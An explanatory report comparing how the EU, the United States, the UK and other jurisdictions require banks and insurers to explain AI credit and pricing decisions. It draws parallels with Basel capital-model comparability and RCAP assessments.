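# Comparing AI explainability requirements across jurisdictions and models

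## What it means for explainability requirements to be comparable

Explainability requirements are rules, or supervisory expectations that work much like rules, that require a firm to be able to give reasons for what its AI systems produce. Banks and insurers often face them because they use models to decide who gets a loan or a policy and at what price. Authorities in different countries define the requirements differently, and there is no agreed way to measure whether a firm has met them. This makes it hard to tell whether a model that passes in one country would pass in another, or whether one firm's explanations are better than a competitor's.

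Suppose a bank uses one model, with the same code and inputs, to score loan applicants in Canada and the United States. It turns down two applicants with identical finances, one in each country, and each country's supervisor asks for an explanation. Both requests are realistic. Friesen (2026), in *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how*, reported that Canadian banks and insurers had less than a year left to prove to regulators how their AI makes decisions. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reported that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks and that their umbrella group has published the questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use for AI. The bank may end up with two quite different explanations of the same model.

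### Explainability and interpretability

Explainability requirements are hard to compare partly because of their vocabulary. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Financial Stability Institute (FSI) of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), defines explainability as the extent to which a model's output can be explained to a human, such as why the model recommended accepting an application. It defines interpretability as the extent to which a human can understand how the model works internally. An interpretable model is therefore also explainable, but the reverse does not always hold. For example, a bank may be able to give reasons for a neural network's output without being able to follow the computation.

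The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses "explainability" and "interpretability" in nearly the opposite way to the FSI. In NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework that the institute is now revising, explainability concerns the mechanisms underlying a system (the "how"), while interpretability concerns the meaning of its output (the "why"). If a supervisor who follows the FSI's usage asked a bank that follows NIST's about "explainability", the bank would describe the system's mechanisms when the supervisor wanted reasons for its decisions.

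Other authorities define explainability differently. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite US agencies that define it as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs, an OECD definition centred on the person affected, and a British definition based on how far people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms, which is closer to what the FSI calls interpretability. Researchers' usage also varies. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human, which is roughly the FSI's explainability, and concedes that a formal definition of explanation "remains elusive". The survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) says that papers with one of the terms in their titles are sometimes about the other, and that even its writers find the literature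 hard to follow. This report uses the FSI's definitions.

### Kinds of explanation

Some models are inherently interpretable, meaning that a person can see from the model itself why it produced a result. A decision tree is a chain of if-then rules that a loan officer could follow step by step. A generalised additive model adds up a separate effect for each input, so the officer can see how income affected the score. Even these models are awkward to compare. Doshi-Velez and Kim asked how to compare a model that is simple because it uses few features with one that is simple because it relies on few prototypes, or typical cases.

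For a black box such as a deep neural network, the bank needs a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a form of feature attribution, gives each input a number for its share in the prediction. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) alters the applicant's data slightly, re-runs the model and fits a simpler model to the results to find the inputs that mattered most. A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to the inputs that would have changed the decision.

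A SHAP chart and a counterfactual can give a refused loan applicant explanations that look nothing alike. The chart might rank credit history first and income second. The counterfactual might mention only income, as in an example quoted by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, where the applicant earned £30,000 and would have received the loan at £45,000. Both explanations could be accurate, because SHAP divides the score among the inputs, while a counterfactual looks for the smallest change that would alter the decision. If one supervisor receives the chart and another receives the counterfactual, they may well conclude that they are looking at different models.

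Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across all applicants, while a local explanation covers one decision, such as why the bank rejected a particular loan application. According to the FSI paper, developers, validators and regulators mostly need global explanations, while customers want local ones. If the bank sends one supervisor a ranking of inputs and the other a set of explanations of individual refusals, the supervisors can't compare them directly, even if both are correct.

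### Duty, assessment and result

Explainability requirements can be comparable in three respects. The first is the legal duty, which covers what the bank must explain, to whom, and for which models. The second is the assessment, which covers what examiners ask for, which documents they read, and how much they accept as enough. The third is the measured result, which is the explanation itself or a score attached to it. Any of these can match while the others differ, as in the example of the two-country bank.

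Suppose Canada and the United States adopt the same sentence obliging banks to explain material credit decisions. The Canadian supervisor accepts a SHAP chart with a page on its limitations. The American examiner puts credit scoring in the highest risk tier and also wants evidence that the explanations stay stable when the inputs change slightly. A bank that submits only the chart and the page on limitations would pass in Canada and fail in the United States, even though the duty is identical. This outcome is plausible. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues stress that explainability is a matter of degree, so a supervisor's finding may well be "yes, to a certain extent", and that the acceptable threshold depends on the context and on what the assessor requires.

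Even when two jurisdictions impose the same duty and their examiners use the same checklist, the explanations can differ if the checklist lets the bank choose the method. For example, the bank's Toronto team might explain the refusals with SHAP and name income as the main factor, while its Ohio team uses LIME and names existing debt.

Identical explanations also don't show that two legal requirements are the same. One country might give applicants a right to reasons while the other only expects the bank to satisfy its supervisor, and the bank could file the same SHAP report in both. The duties could differ further if the bank bought the model from a vendor. Guidelines in the United Arab Emirates treat a third-party model that the firm does not fully understand as unfit for purpose, whereas US guidelines let the firm rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking.

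Bank supervisors already distinguish between these levels. The ECB's *FAQ on the Targeted Review of Internal Models*, which covers a review of models at 65 euro-area banks, lists harmonising supervisory practice as a separate goal from ensuring compliance with the rules and reducing differences in results that are not due to differences in risk.

### Why comparability is wanted, and when difference is legitimate

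The case for comparability is older than AI. The Basel Committee, the group of central banks and supervisors that sets international bank standards, agreed on its first common capital standard in 1988, when differing national standards were distorting competition. *The regulatory framework* (2013), also from the Committee, repeats that reasoning and adds that if methods of calculation are not comparable, some banks look weaker or stronger than they really are, and investors and supervisors lose confidence in the reported figures.

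Much of this also applies to explanations. If a strict examiner makes a bank abandon its best model in one country, the bank is at a disadvantage to a rival with a more lenient examiner. A bank that operates in several countries would like to build and validate its explanations only once. If firms start to report explainability scores, customers and investors will read a higher score as a better model, whether or not the scores are measured the same way.

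Comparable requirements can still call for different explanations. The Basel Committee said that equals should be treated equally, but that "disparate cases must also be treated differently". There are at least two good reasons for explanations to differ, and one is the audience. An auditor can use a technical file that would be worthless to a mortgage applicant. It would help the applicant more to learn that the bank would have approved the loan if their average debt had been 15% lower. NIST also recommends tailoring descriptions to the user's role, knowledge and skill.

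The other reason is risk. A model that sorts internal documents needs less scrutiny than a mortgage model, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest setting the standard according to the riskiness of the use. They find it ironic that a model that is hard to explain already tends to get a higher risk rating, which then brings stricter demands for explanation. They also cite the Canadian bank supervisor and the Global Risk Institute, which named four things that should determine the level of explanation: what needs explaining, the audience, the importance of the use and the complexity of the model. If two countries differ on any of these, their supervisors should receive different explanations. It is hard to tell such differences from those that arise because somebody chose another method or interpreted a rule differently.

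### Capital models as a precedent

Bank supervisors have struggled with the same problem with capital, the part of a bank's funding that absorbs losses before depositors lose money. The capital ratio divides that capital by the bank's risk-weighted assets (RWA), which are its loans and other assets, each counted at a percentage that reflects its risk. APRA's *Risk-weighted assets* (2020), an explainer from the Australian regulator, describes a bank with $100 of assets. Its $30 of cash and government securities are counted at 0%, its $40 of housing loans at 35% and its $30 of business loans at 100%, so its RWA are $44. In a separate example, a bank with $10 of capital has a ratio of 10% when its RWA are $100, but 8.3% if they grow to $120. A bank that could lower its risk weights would therefore need less capital to reach the same ratio.

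Under the Basel rules, banks may, with their supervisor's permission, use internal models to produce the estimates behind those weights, such as the probability that a borrower defaults. Capital regulation is a useful precedent because the firm builds the model, a national supervisor reviews and approves it, and people in other countries want to compare the resulting numbers. Opacity was a problem there too, and the ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* records concerns that complex models had made it harder for supervisors to judge whether banks were capturing risks correctly and consistently. The Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo has used machine learning to calculate its capital requirement for credit risk, so the two subjects have begun to overlap.

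The Basel Committee considers capital rules perfectly comparable if banks with identical risks arrive at the same risk-weighted assets (RWA), if differences in RWA between banks and over time are proportional to differences in risk, and if people can understand and explain any differences. The last condition looks the most attainable for AI explanations. Two filings that disagree could still be comparable in this weaker sense if each bank disclosed its method and data so that a reader could trace the disagreement to its cause.

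Supervisors call a difference in RWA warranted when it reflects risk, and unwarranted when it comes from modelling or supervisory practice. Cannata, Casellina and Chionsini (2020), in *Time to go beyond RWA variability for IRB banks*, a staff paper of the European Banking Authority, set out the possible combinations for two banks:

| | Same average risk weight | Different average risk weights |
|---|---|---|
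| **Same actual risk** | Warranted | Unwarranted: one bank holds less capital for the same risk |
| **Different actual risk** | Unwarranted: both hold the same capital despite different risks | Warranted |

When two banks report different risk weights, an observer needs a separate measure of actual risk to tell whether one bank is understating its risk or has safer loans. Cannata and colleagues examined 67 European banks that used internal models in December 2019. Excluding the extremes, risk-weighted assets ranged from 11.3% to 54.2% of total assets. They write that this spread is a fact, but that calling it too wide is a judgement that needs a benchmark.

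If two banks report that different factors drive their credit models, the models may rely on different inputs, or the analysts may have used different explanation methods on models that behave alike. To tell which is true, a supervisor would need an independent measure of what each model relies on.

For capital, such evidence usually appears eventually, because borrowers either repay or default. Under the Basel Framework, the rulebook that the BIS publishes, banks must regularly compare realised default rates with their estimates for each grade of borrower, update the analysis at least once a year, and raise the estimates if outcomes stay worse than expected. If a bank puts the default probability of a grade at 1% and 3% of those borrowers default year after year, the estimate was too low, and a supervisor in any country can see it. A statement that income accounted for 40% of a refusal can't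 be checked against later events in this way. There are also no universally accepted metrics for the correctness or completeness of an explanation, as the FSI paper notes.

The bank can partially test its explanation with a counterfactual, entering the higher income into the model to see whether the refusal becomes an approval. If it does, the statement is true of the model, but a dozen other changes might have had the same effect, and the test gives no reason to prefer one of them as the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed testing explanations on real tasks, such as whether they help experts find more errors. This is probably the closest thing to an outcome test, but it is expensive, and results with loan officers may not hold for applicants.

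The contrast with capital is weaker for loan portfolios that rarely produce a default. The Basel Committee's *Credit risk* (2026) includes separate guidance on validating estimates for such portfolios, and its *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) lists the scarcity of defaults as one possible reason why banks' estimates differed. These portfolios are the closest parallel to AI explanations in the capital rules, and the same concern about incentives applies to both. The Basel Committee warns that a bank that uses its estimates only for regulatory purposes may try to minimise its capital requirement instead of measuring risk accurately, so it expects banks to use the same estimates in running their business. A bank that prepares explanations only for its supervisor has a similar incentive to choose the ones that look best.

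## What the rules in different jurisdictions require

Two bodies of rules govern AI explanations in finance. Consumer and data-protection laws entitle people to reasons for decisions about them. Under model risk management rules, which cover how a firm documents, validates and monitors its models, a firm should understand its models well enough to defend them to its own reviewers and its supervisor. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found that the model risk guidelines they reviewed did not explicitly cover a firm's responsibility to customers affected by its models. A bank may therefore have to satisfy two authorities that want different explanations of why it refused a customer.

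The same five questions help compare every regime: who must give the explanation, to whom, about what, how anyone tests it, and what happens to a firm that fails to comply.

### EU rights for the person affected

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, the controller (the organisation that decides how to use personal data) must give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, and a recital to the law mentions a right to an explanation of the decision reached (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). Recitals guide interpretation but aren't binding, so lawyers long disagreed about whether people could demand reasons for their own case or only a general description of the system.

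In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what people must be told about automated credit assessments. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, had given the customer a poor automated rating. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the controller must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because most people could not follow it. The Court suggested telling the person how far a change in their data would have changed the result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation.

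The explanation must let the person understand and challenge the decision. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* quotes the Court's requirement that it be "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible". These qualities depend on the text and its reader, so a lender can't establish them by measuring how closely a SHAP chart matches the model. If the controller claims a trade secret, it must show the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Authorities and courts may decide this differently, so two applicants refused by similar models could receive different amounts of detail.

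A credit bureau can owe the explanation instead of the lender. In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a bureau makes an automated decision itself when it calculates a score that a lender relies on heavily. A controller that breaches people's rights under the GDPR risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

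The new Consumer Credit Directive, which member states must apply from 20 November 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023), also gives borrowers a more specific right. According to Mondaq's *Consumer Credit Directive II*, when a lender uses automated processing to assess creditworthiness, the consumer can ask for human intervention, a clear explanation of the assessment, a chance to give their view and a review of the decision. The explanation must include the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effects on the decision.

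Article 86 of the EU AI Act contains a similar right. A person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in a decision, and of the decision's main elements, from the organisation using the system (the deployer). The Act's high-risk uses include credit scoring of individuals and pricing life and health insurance. But Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide the right. Górski (2026) argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that the Consumer Credit Directive takes precedence over Article 86 for credit scoring.

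That reading is plausible for an ordinary consumer loan but less so for a mortgage, which the directive excludes. The EU's separate mortgage rules require a lender to tell applicants that they have been refused and, where relevant, that the decision relied on automated processing, but they don't add a right to an explanation. A mortgage applicant might therefore still need to rely on Article 86 or the GDPR for an explanation.

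Lawyers also disagree about what a sufficient explanation contains. Górski thinks that a technical explanation can satisfy the letter of the law without helping the borrower contest the result, and that the lender should also give a legal justification for its decision. A borrower might learn that being 55 contributed 40% to the refusal, or that the bank would have approved someone of 50. Neither fact would help much, because the borrower can't change their age, although it could support a discrimination claim. If a court adopted Górski's view, lenders would have to file a legal argument, which few explanation tools are built to produce.

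### The AI Act's technical file

The AI Act also requires explanatory material that the applicant never sees. The provider, which develops the system, must make this material available to deployers and the authorities. A bank that builds its own scoring model is both provider and deployer.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, contains the Act's current wording. Under Article 13, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output, and its instructions must describe, "where applicable", any capabilities it has for explaining that output. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account the tools available. In the FSI's terms, these are mostly explainability requirements, because neither article requires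 anyone to follow the computation itself.

Annex IV lists what goes into the technical file. The provider describes the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system optimises for, and the relevance of its parameters. The file also includes signed test reports and the measures that help deployers interpret outputs. A supervisor could learn a good deal from one file but would find it harder to compare two, because the annex doesn't prescribe a method for showing which parameters matter.

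The testing rules also give providers discretion. Providers must test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they define beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. They must declare accuracy levels in the instructions, but the Act doesn't require them to declare how faithful or stable the explanations are. For credit scoring, providers also check their own compliance, without an outside assessor. Two banks could both complete the required documentation even if one promised that its top three reasons would stay the same in 95% of repeated runs and the other set no stability threshold.

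The Act goes further when a system fails to comply. If a national authority finds that a system doesn't comply, it must order corrective action within at most 15 working days. If the operator doesn't act and the authority restricts the system, the authority must notify the European Commission and the other member states, which have three months to object. If one of them objects, the Commission must settle the dispute within six months of the original notification. Providers that breach their duties can also face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The objection process can help make national judgements consistent, but it applies only to adverse findings. If a lenient authority takes no action on a weak explanation, there is no decision for anyone else to review.

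None of these file requirements applies to credit models yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, cited delays in preparing technical standards as one reason for the change. Under the amended timetable on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Models already in use on the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. A bank that launches a scoring model in November 2027 could therefore avoid preparing the file that a competitor would need for an identical model launched a month later.

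It is unclear whether a refused applicant could use Article 86 before December 2027. The article lies outside the postponed sections, and EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives 2 August 2026 as the Act's general starting date. But the right depends on a system being high-risk, and lawmakers postponed the classification rules.

### United States

US bank supervisors moved in the opposite direction in April 2026. The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7, the model risk guidance that had shaped bank practice since 2011, with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the new guidance as most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors won't criticize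 a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

Under SR 26-2, the main audience for an explanation is inside the bank. Independent experts should challenge the model, and validators should assess whether its design makes sense. Where it isn't practical to evaluate the theory behind a model, the agencies suggest "interpretability measures" or benchmarking against other models. They don't specify which measures, or what result would be good enough. A bank could compare its neural network with a logistic regression and find that they mostly agree, without computing any SHAP values.

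The guidance covers conventional AI models but excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call novel and rapidly evolving. It therefore covers a neural network that scores loan applications, but probably not a language model that reads the applicant's documents and recommends a decision. The agencies still expect a bank's own risk management to determine suitable controls for such tools. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies also planned to ask for public information on banks' use of AI.

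The OCC withdrew several older documents at the same time, including its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models and a 2021 handbook for examiners. The handbook defined AI explainability as the extent to which bank staff reasonably understand a model's processes and outcomes, and told examiners to check whether a model's risk rating accounted for explainability. Two of the six national documents that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues compared in September 2025 are therefore no longer in force. The allowance for vendor models that they found in the 2011 guidance is also gone. SR 26-2 acknowledges that a vendor may withhold its code or data, but still treats understanding the vendor's design and development data as sound practice.

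The refused applicant has much firmer rights. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must generally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of their right to request them. Stating only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. The duty is the same whether the lender uses a scorecard, a neural network or a loan officer.

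The official commentary on Regulation B is unusually concrete about how to choose the reasons. It accepts at least two methods for a scoring system. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or furthest below the average of all applicants. These can produce different answers, as in this invented case:

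| Factor | Applicant's points | Average near the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Income | 20 | 35 | **15** | 38 | 18 |
| Credit history | 30 | 40 | 10 | 55 | **25** |

The main reason for the refusal is income with the first comparison group and credit history with the other. Both notices would be acceptable, but an applicant who received both would reasonably suspect that the bank had made a mistake.

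The commentary is also easier to apply to a scorecard than to a neural network. A scorecard gives each factor its own points, so the subtraction is easy. With a neural network, the lender first has to create something like those points with SHAP or another attribution method, and the commentary doesn't specify which method to use.

US notices are also short. According to the commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, and the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against them. A lender that breaks the law can face regulatory action and private lawsuits, with punitive damages of up to $10,000 for an individual claim. The binding US requirement for explanations in lending is therefore a brief letter to the customer. Banks prepare the much longer file for the supervisor under guidance that they can depart from without criticism.

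### Other financial supervisors

Elsewhere, explainability duties are often implicit. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found that only a few national authorities had model risk guidelines, which usually focused on models for calculating regulatory capital. Only a couple of the guidelines explicitly mentioned explainability. The researchers inferred the duty in the rest from other provisions. For example, a board can hardly challenge a model it doesn't understand, and a validator can't easily judge the soundness of a model whose logic nobody can describe. When the duty is implicit, examiners have to decide how much understanding is enough.

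The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) published its model risk principles for banks in 2023. They apply to banks with permission to use internal models for capital, and cover all of those banks' models. Banks should tell a model's users about its merits and limitations, and have the model independently validated. Being hard to explain is one factor that makes a model complex under the principles. The principles are supervisory expectations, so the PRA deals with weaknesses through its normal supervision and has no separate penalty for a bad explanation.

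Canada's bank and insurance supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), issued its final Guideline E-23 in September 2025, effective 1 May 2027. It covers federally regulated banks and insurers and expects stricter controls for riskier models. OSFI's 2023 draft was among the more explicit documents that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed, since it expected validators to ensure that relevant stakeholders could understand the model. Whether a model passes would then depend partly on whom the bank counts as a stakeholder.

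Under the voluntary fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency principles of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), firms should give customers ways to ask about AI-driven decisions, appeal against them and request a review. In November 2025, MAS also proposed guidelines on AI risk management that would cover firms' inventories of AI systems and the controls over them. Switzerland's financial supervisor, FINMA, has reported assessing explainability in greater depth where firms had to justify decisions to clients, investors or auditors. This suggests that the audience affects the assessment even without a separate legal test.

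For insurance, the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) published an application paper in July 2025 on how its existing principles apply to AI. It advises national supervisors to require meaningful explanations of AI outcomes, especially where these materially affect customers or solvency. An insurer might use Shapley values (the basis of SHAP) or LIME, provided it recognises their limits. If those tools aren't good enough for a risky use, it could switch to a simpler model. If a very complex system can't reach the desired level of explainability, the insurer should consider guardrails and human oversight, and document them.

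This flexibility is sensible for insurers but makes them hard to compare. Under the same guidance, one insurer may file a set of Shapley values and another a plan for human review. The plan might protect customers better, but it contains no explanation to compare with the Shapley values.

The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) took a similar approach in its August 2025 opinion on AI governance. The opinion, addressed to national supervisors, covers insurance AI that the AI Act neither prohibits nor classes as high-risk. Insurers should be able to explain outcomes meaningfully, in a form suited to the audience, and can use other safeguards where full explanation isn't possible. Car insurance pricing falls under this opinion, while health insurance pricing for individuals is on the AI Act's high-risk list. An insurer that used the same kind of model for both would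 have a legal duty to keep an Annex IV file for the health insurance model, but would face a more flexible supervisory expectation for the car insurance model.

### Numerical tests and rules for frontier developers

None of these regimes sets a minimum explainability score, and so far technical standards don't either, so a bank that reports a faithfulness score of 0.8 has no official figure to compare it with. In 2025 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC issued ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification that helps organisations choose among approaches to explaining AI systems but has no pass mark. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, are responsible for the standards that will support the AI Act. Those will matter more, because the law presumes that a provider complies if it follows a standard that the EU has formally recognised.

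The EU's general-purpose AI code, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all apply to developers of the most capable general-purpose models. None of them requires a developer to submit interpretability evidence, such as an analysis of a circuit (the part of a neural network said to produce a given behaviour). The EU code includes a form for documenting a model, which could help a bank that licenses one. The two state laws focus on published safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents. A developer may include interpretability research in its safety documents, but its customers can't rely on receiving it.

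### Whether shared words have shared meanings

"Meaningful", "transparent" and "high-risk" appear in the rules of several jurisdictions, but regulators may not mean the same things by them. *Measuring Cross-Jurisdictional Transfer of Medical Device Risk Concepts with Explainable AI* (Han and Ceross, 2026) is one of the few attempts to measure this. It compares how the EU, the United States and China sort medical devices into risk classes. All three refer to risk, but the EU applies explicit rules, the United States relies heavily on similarity to devices already on the market, and China matches products to a catalogue.

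Han and Ceross extracted seven risk factors from the EU rules, including whether a device is implantable, how invasive it is and whether a patient uses it for more than 30 days. They trained models to predict the risk class of 141,942 devices, first from each device's text description and then from the description plus the seven factors. If the EU's risk concepts worked the same way abroad, adding the factors should have improved predictions there. They measured the improvement using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a model finds most devices in a class without including many from other classes.

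| Devices | Improvement, same keyword method everywhere | Improvement, method adapted to each jurisdiction |
|---|---:|---:|
| EU | 0.006 | 0.192 |
| China | 0.004 | 0.024 |
| United States | 0.003 | 0.006 |

The large EU figure is circular, because the adapted method took the factors from the classification rule recorded for each device. The gain for China is small, and Han and Ceross attribute at least 80% of it to the extraction method. When they controlled for device type, the gain shrank to between 0.004 and 0.016. Factors based on the Chinese and US systems added almost nothing in other jurisdictions. Han and Ceross conclude that shared vocabulary did not produce classification logic that works across borders.

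The near-zero results are weaker evidence for this than they look. When the same keyword method was used for every jurisdiction, the factors barely improved predictions even for the EU, whose rules certainly use them. The keywords came from text that the model already had. If a device's description contains the word "implant", adding a separate "implantable" label may not improve the prediction, however much the regulator cares about implants. The test could therefore miss a concept that all three regulators share.

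The study's more convincing result comes from a model trained on US and Chinese devices and applied to the EU. It almost completely failed to recognise the EU's lowest class, Class I (F1 of 0.001), and put 97.9% of those devices in Class II. The EU places a device in Class I when no rule puts it in a higher class, whereas US and Chinese regulators assign particular product types to Class I. Adjusting for the different share of Class I devices didn't help, but leaving the class out raised average performance from 0.384 to 0.745. Han and Ceross acknowledge that differences in language and data may have contributed, but Class I clearly covers different things in the EU than in the other two systems.

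Implantable and invasive devices tended to fall into the highest class in all three systems. Regulators can apparently have similar intuitions about what is dangerous even when they define their categories differently.

AI rules in finance have a similar problem with "risk". Under the AI Act, a model that scores individuals' creditworthiness is generally high-risk because the Act lists that use, however small the lender is. Under SR 26-2, the bank judges a model's materiality from its purpose and the size of the business that depends on it, and may decide that a model for a small loan portfolio is immaterial. The amount of explanation required depends on this classification in both places, so the same model could need a full technical file in the EU and little more than monitoring in the United States.

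### One declined applicant in three jurisdictions

Suppose a large bank uses the same neural network to decide automatically on unsecured personal loans in the EU, the United States and the UK. The bank built the model itself and launched it in 2028. It refuses three applicants with the same finances. Its SHAP analysis ranks short credit history as the most important factor and income as the second. A counterfactual test shows that each applicant would have been approved with 5,000 more in annual income.

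The EU applicant can ask for an explanation of which data the bank used, how it used them and how they affected the result. The income counterfactual would be useful, given the Court's suggestion in Dun & Bradstreet. The applicant can also ask for a person to intervene and review the decision. A page listing SHAP values would probably fail, because most borrowers would find it hard to understand or challenge.

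The US applicant could receive a notice listing limited credit experience and income insufficient for the amount requested, and that may well be enough. Regulation B doesn't require the bank to mention the extra 5,000 or offer a human review. But the reasons it gives must be the principal ones, so the bank couldn't send only the income counterfactual if credit history had counted for more.

UK data-protection law, as amended in 2025, is closer to the EU's. The bank must tell the applicant about a significant decision made solely by automated means, and let them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The applicant can also request meaningful information about the logic involved. UK courts may consider the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, but they don't have to follow it. The EU letter would be a good starting point in the UK, but the bank's lawyers would need to change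 the rights and complaint routes it describes.

The files behind these letters overlap more than the letters do:

| Document | Reusable? | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the model's design, inputs and limitations | Yes | The EU file needs the specific contents of Annex IV |
| Record of training data and model versions | Yes | Little, if the model really is identical |
| Validation plan and test code | Mostly | The bank must rerun tests on local borrowers |
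| Overall ranking of inputs | Partly | The ranking may change with the local population |
| Counterfactual for the applicant | Partly | Useful in the EU and UK, but no substitute for the principal reasons in the US |
| Letter explaining the refusal | No | Contents, deadlines and rights differ |
| Human-review procedure | EU and UK only | Regulation B has no equivalent right |
| Risk classification | No | Each regime uses its own criteria |
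| EU declaration of conformity | No | The document certifies compliance with EU law only |

The bank would save money by writing the technical description once, but it would find it much harder to reuse the documents in which it explains the refusal or judges whether its explanation is adequate. If it sent the counterfactual to the EU applicant and the principal reasons to the American applicant, they would get different accounts of the same refusal, and neither jurisdiction's supervisor would have grounds to object.

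## How the Basel Committee compares national rules and bank models

With bank capital, too, two countries could adopt the same Basel standards and still require different amounts for the same loan, without either supervisor doing anything wrong. In 2012 the Basel Committee set up the Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) to measure such differences. The programme tracks when member countries adopt each standard, grades their written rules against the Basel text, and compares the results of different banks' models.

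Neither comparison would be easy to copy for AI explanations. The Committee needs an agreed text to grade a country's rules against and results in a common unit to compare models, and explainability so far has neither. Even with both, the Committee has found the work slow and the results hard to interpret.

### Grading national rules

An assessment under the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025) takes about a year and starts with the country assessing itself. A team of outside experts then compares the country's rules with the Basel standard line by line. One assessor flags everything that isn't clearly compliant, and a second removes items whose wording differs but whose outcome would be practically the same. The team discusses the remaining items with the national authorities, and may also meet banks without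 the authorities present.

Next, the team assesses how much each deviation matters by estimating its effect on the reported ratios of a sample of banks, which normally covers at least 60% of the relevant banking assets. For example, if a country lets banks treat some companies as safer than the Basel text does, the team estimates how much lower the sample banks' capital ratios would be without that concession. It can't quantify every deviation, such as a missing rule on the governance of models, so it sometimes relies on judgement. It also considers whether a deviation that is harmless today could become significant within three years.

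The grade depends on the combined effect of all the deviations:

| Grade | Effect on financial stability or on fair competition between countries |
|---|---|
| Compliant | None |
| Largely compliant | Limited |
| Partially non-compliant (called "materially non-compliant" until 2025) | Significant |
| Non-compliant | Severe, or the country hasn't adopted the standard |

Each component of the standard gets a grade, and the country then gets an overall grade. The overall grade should normally be no more than one step above the lowest component grade. Stricter rules in one area don't make up for weaker rules in another. A separate team reviews the draft, and the Committee approves the report by consensus. The assessed country can comment but takes no part in the decision.

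A country can also improve its grade by changing its rules before the assessment's cut-off date. This may be the procedure's most useful feature, because it gives the authorities a deadline and a reason to meet it. By the end of 2014, many of the assessed jurisdictions had brought their regulations closer to the Basel text.

Only rules that banks and supervisors treat as binding count towards the grade. The assessors ask whether a court would uphold the document, whether the consequences of ignoring it are clear, and whether banks believe that ignoring it would at least displease the supervisor. The non-binding US guidance on model risk, SR 26-2, would probably fail this test. Peer reviewers of explainability rules might therefore conclude that the United States had none for bank models, even if every large American bank followed the guidance.

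The assessors also don't check whether banks follow the rules or how well supervisors enforce them, and they don't grade choices that the Basel text leaves to each country. Two countries could both be graded "compliant" even though one supervisor routinely approves models that the other would reject. This gap would be wider for explainability rules, because they rely on words such as "meaningful" and leave most of the decision to the examiner.

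### The EU's grade in 2014

In December 2014 the Committee gave the EU an overall grade of "materially non-compliant", the second lowest. The Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union* (2014) covered the nine member states that then belonged to the Committee. It came out on the same day as the Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the United States*. The component grades for the two were fairly similar:

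| Grade | EU components | US components |
|---|---:|---:|
| Compliant | 8 | 7 |
| Largely compliant | 4 | 4 |
| Materially non-compliant | 1 | 2 |
| Non-compliant | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **14** | **13** |

The EU's worst grade was for counterparty credit risk, the risk that the other party to a derivative fails to pay. The Basel text requires banks to hold capital against a fall in the value of derivatives when the other party becomes less creditworthy, but the EU had exempted some derivatives. The EU's rules for the IRB approach, under which banks estimate credit risk inputs themselves, were graded "materially non-compliant", mainly because of how they treated loans to small businesses, larger companies and governments.

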